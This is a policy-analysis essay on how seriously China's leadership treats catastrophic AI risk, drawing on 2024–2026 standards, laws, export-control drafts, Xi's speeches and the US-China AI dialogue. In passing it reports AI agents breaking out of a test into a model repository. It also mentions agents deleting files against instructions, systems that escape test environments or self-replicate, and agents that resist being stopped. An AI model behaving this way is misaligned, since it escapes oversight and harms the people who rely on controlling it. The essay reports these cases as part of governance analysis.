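CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means roughly "China AI development and safety research network", which puts development first and does not mention an association.

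CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks abroad and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA would take on domestic work. Some of its members evaluate models for risks ranging from damage to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's leaders have said that the government supports them, which the researchers find credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

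Singer and his colleagues thought the state backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, though they believed the experts were sincere. They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of the group's influence at home. CnAISDA gained attention there, but not more power. According to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*, it hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, and the organisers issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals but no clear means of carrying them out. Chinese companies also renewed their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing, and that no Chinese signatory of similar pledges made in Seoul in 2024 had kept them.

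The sign Sheehan described appeared, but without the testing that would have made it informative. Even a leadership indifferent to AI risk would gladly approve a body that gives China a seat at meetings and places no burden on its companies.

### Beside earthquakes and epidemics

The National Emergency Response Plan sets out officials' responsibilities in a disaster. The February 2025 revision lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Some Western researchers who want China to require safety testing have argued that this shows officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. They add that Chinese emergency law covers prevention as well as response, so the government already has a legal basis for making companies look for dangerous capabilities before release.

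The first half of the argument depends on what the list is for. An emergency plan has to cover any event that several agencies must handle together, including a failure of AI systems in hospitals or a wave of fake videos that starts a bank run, even if nobody died. Officials who had only such events in mind would still have put AI on the same list.

The listing also adds little evidence for anyone who has already counted the placement of the plenum clause. Seven months earlier, the Resolution had grouped AI with disaster relief and biosafety in task 51, and officials revising an emergency plan would naturally have carried over a new hazard from such a high-ranking text.

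Later events favour the modest interpretation. In September 2025 TC260, a standards committee, issued guidelines on emergency response, which AI Safety in China covered that autumn. This is a small step if the government expects an AI disaster comparable to an earthquake. A public exercise, or a rule on when officials may order a company to shut a model down, would be stronger evidence that it does.

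The legal half of the argument is sounder. But if the government has had the power to demand such tests all along, then with each year it doesn't use that power, it becomes a little less likely that the government acutely fears AI risk.

### What companies do have to test

The safety rules that companies must meet are mostly about content. The CAC's generative AI standards of spring 2025 took effect on 1 November that year. According to Colville, a developer can't legally launch a model without meeting them.

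Colville set out to rebut Singer, who had seen "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in the December 2024 safety pledge. Companies signed the pledge while the standards were being drafted, so Colville interprets its promise of "red-teaming" (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) by what the term means in the standards. The standards' supplementary sample questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art as possible extremism.

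He then tested models from companies that had signed the pledge or helped to draft the standards. When he asked in English for exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work in preserving ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes and added similar praise. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". A handful of questions to three chatbots is too few to measure how often they censor, but the answers are what one would expect from the standards.

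Colville ends by noting that some Western lists of catastrophic risks include authoritarian governments using AI to control what people know. China Media Project argues that, by this standard, the Chinese practice of AI safety is itself part of the danger.

Other documents support his reading of the word "safety." Georgetown's CSET translated a draft of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. Its translators noted that the draft defines safety to include censoring criticism of party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. They also translated the final text of the regulator's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, one of the spring 2025 standards, and doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

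Colville has shown what the state is willing to enforce. His evidence doesn't rule out a separate worry about weapons or loss of control, but it weakens the excuse that testing for such dangers is impractical, at least for weapons. The excuse is more reasonable for measuring what a model could do if it tried to deceive its testers, which is much harder.

### "AI Plus" and the second framework

In August 2025, four months after the study session, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, public services and government. The plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It was the first high-level plan after the session to repeat Xi's request for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the most concrete safety measure in the readout. But the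 risks it names are opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination, so the State Council seems to have understood the request as being about everyday faults.

Three weeks later TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework, the main evidence cited by analysts who see real concern. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) gives three reasons for taking it seriously.

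They argue that the content changed. In the new version, TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and said terrorists might get this knowledge from AI systems that search outside sources. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

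They also argue that the intended readers were Chinese, even though both versions came with an official English translation. TC260 launched version 2.0 at the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, the week before the United Nations General Assembly met. At the UN, China instead presented a vague initiative on spreading AI through other countries' economies.

Their last reason is that such documents in China tend to become rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards took effect within a year. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to "extremely serious".

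The argument about the audience is the best of the three because it rules out the easiest explanation for including the extreme risks, which is that they were meant to impress foreigners. The argument about content is somewhat overstated. Sheehan and Singer present the exclusion of weapons data from training as a countermeasure in version 2.0, but version 1.0 gave the same advice in nearly the same words. The circuit breakers and the appendix are better examples of what version 2.0 added.

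The record on standards is mixed. The first standards TC260 completed under the 2024 framework required labels on AI-generated content, which are useful against fraud but also help censors. If extreme risks had been the priority, the early standards should have included something on weapons or human control.

Sheehan and Singer call the framework non-binding, expect content control to remain prominent, and write that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk". They leave open how the party ranks the framework's nearly thirty risks.

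Two months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry and a member of CnAISDA, scored AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It judged loss of control linked to AGI to be very severe but unlikely soon, and gave it "medium-low" priority with long-term monitoring. Leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher. AI Safety in China expressed surprise that the 58-page report did not cover weapons, since CAICT's president had stressed the subject before. CAICT does not speak for the Politburo, but it runs many of the state's evaluations. Its ranking explains how officials could sincerely list loss of control in every framework and still leave it out of the rules.

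### The laws

A supervision system that binds companies normally needs a law. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026, and added one article on AI. Under that article, the state supports basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and 安全监管, and promotes the use of AI. The plenum clause uses the same four characters, 安全监管, and no other statute has come closer to its wording. However, the article describes what the state will do, and AI Safety in China found no new binding duties in it for developers.

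The State Council first announced a comprehensive AI law in 2023, and it is still pending. The legislative plans of May 2025 did not make it a priority, though Xi had asked for faster work on AI laws a month earlier. Legal scholars have written their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of them, wrote in late 2025 that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems, citing warnings that superintelligent AI could threaten human survival. He conceded that Chinese lawyers did not agree on the need for a comprehensive law. In April 2026, two articles in state media called conditions "not ripe" for such a law, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

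The official tone changed that summer. In July China Daily introduced an interview with two legal scholars, *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), by saying that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the agency was speeding up lawmaking to cover the whole life of a model, from data and computing power to use. According to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report on his remarks, *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with a transition period to ease the burden.

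Three days later the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. Its AI business was to ratify the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That organisation gives China a place at the centre of AI diplomacy, which either kind of leadership would want.

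By the odds test, the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, does little to show which reading is right. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee called for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms for AI, but this repeats Xi's April list almost word for word and follows a longer passage on AI Plus and seizing the high ground in industrial applications. Báo Mới reports that under the plan the government will also keep encouraging open AI development.

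### Agents and the release gate

In 2026 the state did begin to write rules about AI that acts on its own. It was responding to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly early in the year and led Chinese cybersecurity agencies to issue a series of warnings. TC260, which had recently set up a working group on AI safety, then published a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats from agents. Most were near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

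In May the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users must keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said would be the world's first.

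"Operational" makes the phrase narrower than the Western one. It covers cases such as an agent deleting a company's files against instructions, which a planner would want rules about even without worrying about superintelligence. The same controls would also help with the larger danger, since a developer that can detect and stop a misbehaving agent has some defence against one that resists. The May policy is the first item in the record that obliges companies to work on something close to loss of control. It is hard to explain as censorship or self-reliance, but ordinary cybersecurity is a sufficient explanation.

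A requirement to test AI models before release looked closer by midsummer. At a State Council meeting on 29 June, Premier Li Qiang's government asked officials to keep to a minimum standard of AI safety and to improve testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to "gate model releases". Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) went further in its headline, which alludes to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The headline is right in that the CAC's filing system is a gate, but what officials check for before release remains a question.

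The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that the state is focused on familiar problems. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. In May, the national computer emergency centre had announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity testing* (2026) classed as still under deliberation. CAICT has added frontier risks to its own benchmark, but it invites companies to register for its assessments, so they are not a condition of release. After visiting the 2026 World AI Conference, the Asia Society reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security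 and content, and less with catastrophic misuse or AI beyond human control. It also found that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance.

Companies publish little that would show otherwise. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the counts:

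31 ÷ 857 = 3.6 per cent with published safety results for that model

9 ÷ 857 = 1.1 per cent with results at or before launch

Companies may test in private, and the sample goes back to years when few developers anywhere tested for catastrophic risks, so the figures are weak evidence of what the leaders fear. They make it unlikely, however, that the state was requiring companies to publish safety results before launch.

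### Framework 3.0 and the export list

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, again at the cybersecurity week and under the CAC's guidance. The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as beginning to improve itself recursively and warns that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. Besides the four governance principles in version 1.0, version 3.0 has a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, and a long appendix on managing the risks of agents.

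The framework's wording is much closer to Western fears than anything from 2024. But TC260 still calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), as it did two years before, and the framework is still only advisory.

The strongest legal language came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the proposed bans include AI systems that are highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and replicating themselves. Frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or placed in the top ten of a recognised ranking.

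The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This is the first draft Chinese rule to tie a ban to something like self-replication, which neither censorship nor industrial growth explains. The draft also sets the computing threshold that TC260 left blank in 2024.

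But the ban would apply only at the border, so a Chinese company could still build such a system and run it inside China, where an accident would hurt Chinese people first. The other 17 additions are solar and biomedical technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the catalogue as a toolbox of dependencies that China can use against other countries. The draft is therefore at least as consistent with a government that wants bargaining power as with one that fears its own models.

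Open release complicates this objection, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so stopping a dangerous model at the border would be a real safety measure. It is unclear how much the ministries would stop, because they have promised "automatic licences" for open-source exports and exempted technology already in the public domain. Companies have had to register transfers since 16 October, but the bans and licences are not yet final.

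### Whether the 2024 call has been met

The plenum set itself a 2029 deadline, so having an unfinished system in 2026 does not break its commitment. The Resolution's pollution clause suggests a fair standard for judging that system. The clause centres on permits, and a similar system for AI would need an authority that can refuse permission to a developer whose model is too dangerous.

China has such an authority for content, the CAC, and largely had it before the plenum. For research projects, the April 2026 measures require universities and companies to set up ethics committees that review work before it proceeds, and certain high-risk projects also need expert review. These requirements add to what existed in 2024, though the first reviewers may work for the institution they review. For models that might help build weapons or evade human control, no rule published by early November 2026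 gives an agency both a test to apply and the power to reject a model. China has therefore answered the call only in part, and has done least about the risks that the endorsement reading concerns.

Part of the difficulty is organisational. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes a gap, in both countries, between those who know how to evaluate advanced models and those with the authority to act on the results. In China, bodies such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have the expertise, but authority rests with the CAC and the ministries. A leadership that cared a great deal could order the gap closed, but closing it would still take time.

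The timing of the state's measures also limits what they can show about the two texts. The measures closest to catastrophic risk date from May 2026 or later, when officials had OpenClaw and Mythos to consider, and in July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the model repository Hugging Face. Leaders who were indifferent in 2024 could have become worried by then. The state's slower response in 2024 and 2025 is a better guide to what the leaders believed when they approved the Resolution and when Xi addressed the Politburo. It fits the middle view best, because the state set strict rules for content and ambitious targets for adoption but addressed extreme risks only in non-binding documents.

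The mandatory standard for agents will be the next good evidence of how seriously China's leaders take the risk of losing control of AI. If developers can pass it by writing a policy on data leaks, it will belong with the cybersecurity rules. If the final text requires a test of whether an agent can be stopped when it resists, and bans the sale of agents that fail, the state will have restricted developers in a way that leaders indifferent to that risk would have had little reason to.

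## Other statements by Chinese leaders, 2025 to 2026

Chinese leaders spoke about AI on many occasions besides the Third Plenum and the April 2025 study session, and those statements help test the two readings. Leaders who feared a catastrophe would probably raise it repeatedly with different audiences and become more specific as the technology improved, while leaders repeating a formula would use it only when the occasion called for it.

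| Date | Speaker and occasion | Main audience | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, World Economic Forum in Davos | Foreign | Unrestrained competition between countries |
| 28 February 2025 | Xi, study session on "a safer China" | Party | AI as one of several public safety hazards |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang, World AI Conference in Shanghai | Foreign | A few countries and companies keeping AI to themselves |
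| 28 November 2025 | Xi, study session on online governance | Party | Disorder online |
| 30 January 2026 | Xi, study session on future industries | Party | "Related risks" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference in Shanghai | Foreign and Chinese | Misuse and loss of control |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen | American | AI outside human control |

### Ding Xuexiang and the gray rhino

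Ding is the executive vice-premier, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the party's commission on science and technology. At Davos he warned against unchecked global competition in AI and called it a "gray rhino", a term for neglected dangers that Xi had used in 2019. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), this was the first time anyone had applied the label to international competition in AI. Concordia AI read this as a sign of growing concern, because top officials rarely apply the label to a particular risk, and its use in finance had tended to coincide with government action.

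The comparison with finance proved weak, since the state issued no binding rule on extreme AI risks in the year after Ding's speech.

In the translation that MIRI quotes, Ding said the gray rhino would appear if "reckless competition among countries" continued. American export controls were then keeping advanced chips from China, so its government would have benefited from less intense competition whether or not it feared the technology.

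Ding denied that safety and development conflict. He compared AI to driving on a highway, where a driver who cannot trust the brakes does not dare to speed up. Costigan similarly read the safety paragraph of the April readout as a condition for faster development.

Five weeks after Davos, Xi led a Politburo study session on building "a safer China". Concordia AI reports that the session put AI risks under public security, along with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, and called for preventing harm in all these fields. This list nearly matches the one in task 51 of the Resolution. It supports Sheehan's view that the leaders, not only the drafters, had come to group AI with physical hazards to the public. It adds little about how dangerous they thought AI was, because a session on public security would naturally follow the Resolution's categories.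 The session also makes the April readout less surprising, since the Politburo had already discussed AI as a hazard two months earlier.

### Li Qiang's complaint

Premier Li Qiang, the party's second-ranking leader, opened the 2025 World AI Conference three months after the April session. He wanted countries to form a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible, which is close to the last paragraph of the April readout. He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the problems, according to a press report archived in News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. The report also mentions a "potential loss of technological control", but that phrase is the journalist's, from a general list of ethical questions about AI.

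Li spoke days after the Trump administration published a strategy of light regulation, which gave China an easy chance to look like the responsible power. China's leaders would have taken that chance whether or not they were worried about AI risk. The speech is therefore better evidence of what they wanted from global governance than of their concern about risk. In mid-2025 they largely wanted access to chips and a say in the rules.

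### Two study sessions on other subjects

Xi's next two relevant study sessions were on neighbouring subjects. They are useful because, if he had come to see AI as a possible source of catastrophe, his remarks might show some sign of it.

On 28 November 2025 the Politburo studied how to govern the internet, with a lecture by the law professor Shi Jianzhong. Xi wanted a "clean and correct atmosphere" in cyberspace and told platforms and popular accounts to spread "positive energy". The Georgetown centre CSET concluded in the introduction to its translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), that the party still worried about its control of online discussion, but that Xi seemed to see AI as more of a help to that control than a threat.

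CSET's reading complicates both camps' arguments. If Xi thinks AI strengthens his hold on public opinion, he has a reason to want more of it, which suits the boilerplate reading. But if he was fairly relaxed about AI and censorship, the "unprecedented" risks he had spoken of in April were less likely to be about censorship, and Colville's account of what "safety" means would fit the CAC better than it fits Xi. One session is weak evidence for either inference.

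The Politburo's January 2026 study session was on "future industries", a party term for fields at an early stage of development. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the think tank that had ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority a couple of months earlier. Most of Xi's remarks were about companies, finance, talent and breakthroughs in core technology. Near the end, according to the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), he told officials to balance development and security, find effective ways to regulate and "guard against related risks", with both flexibility and good management.

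Rebecca Arcesati has written that Xi "sounded the alarm" about loss of control at this session, in a discussion of future technologies in general. The published readout does not support this. The Chinese text does not contain the word for loss of control (失控), and Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), has only the phrase "prevent related risks". Arcesati may have seen a fuller version of the speech, since the party sometimes releases one later. Judging by the readout alone, Xi's language about risk was weaker in January 2026 than in April 2025.

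### "Forestall loss of control"

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Arcesati points out that, until then, his fullest remarks on AI had come from study sessions, which outsiders know only through summaries. The government published his full conference speech in Chinese and English.

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four "observations", on innovation, safety, culture and global governance. Under safety, he said countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, guard against misuse, and keep the technology "always under human control". In the closing paragraph, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

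Much of this repeated earlier statements. The systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response come from the April 2025 readout, as does nearly all of a later passage on China's own laws and ethical norms. "Always under human control" dates from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Chinese diplomats had also expressed the fear behind the new phrase before. In July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button", as MIRI records. Xi instead compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

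Three things were new. Xi himself used the word 失控 ("loss of control") about AI. He linked the April measures to human control, whereas the readout had given their purpose as making AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also distinguished risks that arise inside a system (内生) from those that follow from it (衍生).

The official English translation of the closing sentence begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must" and then lists several duties. In the Chinese text of Xi's speech on a bilingual government page, each duty grows with the speed of the technology. The faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve (完善) their measures against loss of control, and the more precisely they must judge the degree of regulation. Xi was therefore warning against clumsy rules as well as missing ones. The verb "improve" also implies that some measures already exist.

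After the words on human control, he said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name anyone, but China makes this complaint about American export controls.

The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept "always under human control" and the complaint but left out the sentence about loss of control. The omission suggests that the ministry, unlike many foreigners, did not see that sentence as the main news. It does not mean that the ministry disliked the sentence, since people shortening a long speech often cut the closing flourishes first.

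### How China specialists read the speech

DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collected comments from five specialists, and three of them wrote at some length about risk.

Arcesati called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She took the phrase to mean AI systems going wrong, and thought "inherent" risks might point to a worry that design flaws could make models behave unpredictably. But she did not think that the speech or other policy signals showed concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. One reason was an essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal. Its idea of human control was broader and included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone could hold that view without ever thinking about the main subject of Western debate,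 superintelligent systems that might end humanity.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Xi's attitude had shifted in a "subtle but meaningful" way. She wrote that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or include it in a list. Here it came second of four, and a few days earlier Xi had spent more time than usual on AI safety at a national science and technology conference. His remarks at that conference partly answer the objection that he was performing for foreigners.

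Lu attributed the shift to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, she wrote, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority concern and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, the leaders have two reasons to talk differently. The danger is more immediate for China, and the country needs to reassure foreign customers and governments that it shares their worries. Lu did not claim to know which reason mattered more.

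Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China focused on open-source models. Many people had wondered whether Chinese companies could keep releasing them, given the cost of training and the growing danger of misuse. Schaefer took the speech to mean that Beijing was not ready to end these releases, because cheap Chinese models could make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She also expected tighter regulation soon, most likely more pre-release testing of what models can do and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

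Her forecast about open source has held up. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, and the October draft of export controls included automatic licences for open-source exports. Her forecast about testing had not come true by early November, because no rule required companies to test for dangerous capabilities.

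Of the other two contributors, Costigan thought Xi was speaking mainly to developing countries, which were more likely than Washington to welcome his promises of equal access. She doubted, though, that China would put diversity above its own political preferences. The second, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, attended the smaller sessions, where people argued over whether AI agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. A government could ask these questions without fearing superintelligence.

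### What American advocates quote

MIRI has made the most direct use of Chinese leaders' words in American debate. It issued two memos titled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, both meant to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. The first, from April 2026, mentions the Third Plenum once, in a quotation from a 2024 article in The Economist, and does not mention the April 2025 study session. The second, from July, opens with Xi's speech in Shanghai and drops the Economist quotation, so it cites neither the Plenum nor the study session. Xi had by then spoken publicly about loss of control, which left an advocate with little use for a half-sentence from the Plenum's reform programme.

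The memos quote accurately but selectively. MIRI quoted the sentence in Xi's safety passage that ends with human control, but omitted the next one, about overstretching national security. It quoted Li on the need for a global framework, but not on chips. It also listed officials' statements alongside those of scientists such as Yi Zeng, who has warned of human extinction but does not speak for the Politburo. A reader would learn that China talks about shared risk, but not what it may ask for in return for cooperation, which probably includes looser American controls on chips.

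Sheehan has moved in the other direction. In 2024 he made the best-known case for the importance of the plenum clause, but *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), published six days after Xi's speech, quotes none of the leaders' statements. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would act on the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments would share some methods for testing models, such as tests for the ability to design a pathogen or evade human control. Each would also learn enough about the other's safeguards not to assume the worst. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

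Sheehan's plan does not depend on whether Xi means what he says. He writes that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but that a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Such conversations are a better test than speeches, because it is much harder to fake knowledge of how to test a model than to repeat a phrase about human control. Sheehan also says the United States should walk away if China treats safety as something to trade for chips.

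*Ahead of Beijing* (2026), by Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, also relies on conversations. It describes a six-day trip in April, when the three argued in Shanghai and Beijing that loss of control over AI threatens both countries. They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They do not cite Xi, and the researchers, officials and industry people they met were presumably more interested in the subject than the average Chinese official.

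ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation recorded before the May summit between Trump and Xi, contains more doubt about what Beijing thinks. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China on President Biden's National Security Council, recalled that the Chinese at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" when they tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda. He said Beijing agreed after realising that the subject carried little risk for it and that the world was looking to the two powers for leadership. His account covers the period of the Third Plenum and describes a government that had diplomatic reasons to talk about AI safety but was in no great hurry to do so.

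In the same conversation, Sheehan offered what he called a "half-baked take" on misuse. He said that Americans who want to make AI risk vivid talk about terrorists with biological weapons, while China has been more sceptical because it does not feel besieged by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, saying he knew of no government that planned for worst cases as obsessively as Xi's. He thought that if Chinese leaders worried less about such weapons, it was because they did not believe AI added much to existing dangers, and that this belief might be changing. If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials may not care about one of the main risks Americans want to discuss in any dialogue, but if Gewirtz is right, a convincing demonstration that AI adds to the danger could change their minds quickly.

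Xi's remarks on loss of control are the most specific thing he has said about AI risk, and many people in Washington admire them. It is hard to find a named American sceptic of cooperation who argues that he does not mean them. American officials who distrust China base their case on rivalry with it, and Trump objects to regulation itself. The closest reading of the speech came from Arcesati, a China specialist in Germany who took no position against talks.

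### The dialogue since September 2026

In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to set up a government dialogue on AI. That month, Sheehan thought the American side was pushing the subject because Mythos had alarmed Washington. He had heard that some Chinese officials regarded Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken.

Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited the White House at the end of that week, and he and the US president agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

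The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so Xi's agreement, if he did agree, doesn't show whether he expects machines far more capable than people. Xinhua continued to use "AI" in its reports in November.

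On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Americans expected to use the talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

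Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cited Xinhua. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The details of the incident channel had not yet been settled.

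Bessent later told an American broadcaster that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his statement alongside Xinhua's, which mentions human control but not the armed forces. The agreement would extend one that Xi made with Biden in November 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. It concerns who gives orders, so both governments could keep to it even if a laboratory in either country lost control of a model.

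Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over advanced chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Two years earlier, under Biden, Americans were pressing a reluctant Beijing to discuss AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi raised human control himself, while Trump warned against rules. This is some evidence of greater Chinese interest, though Xi also had an incentive to emphasise the subject because Trump's position made him look prudent.

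### Vindication or a later change of mind

An analyst who held the endorsement reading in 2025 might now argue that Xi's 2026 speech makes explicit what he had meant all along. In it, Xi named loss of control and presented the monitoring and warning systems he had called for in April 2025 as a means of keeping AI under human control.

The argument has some force, because leaders do not usually invent a purpose for an existing request. But Xi could have attached an old list of measures to a newer worry, and the statements between the two speeches suggest that he did. Li talked mainly about access. The session on future industries mentioned risks only briefly, without specifying them. Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's framework of September 2025 what its passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what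 they thought about it. The framework came out five months after the session at which, on the endorsement reading, the top leaders were already taking catastrophe seriously.

A rough calculation shows how much the order of events matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% chance that the leaders were seriously worried by April 2025, a 25% chance that they would become worried later, and a 50% chance of neither. All the figures in this calculation are guesses.

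| | Worried by April 2025 | Became worried later | Not seriously worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of the vague statements from July 2025 to January 2026 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of the July 2026 wording | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Product of the three | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Revised estimate | 27% | 44% | 29% |

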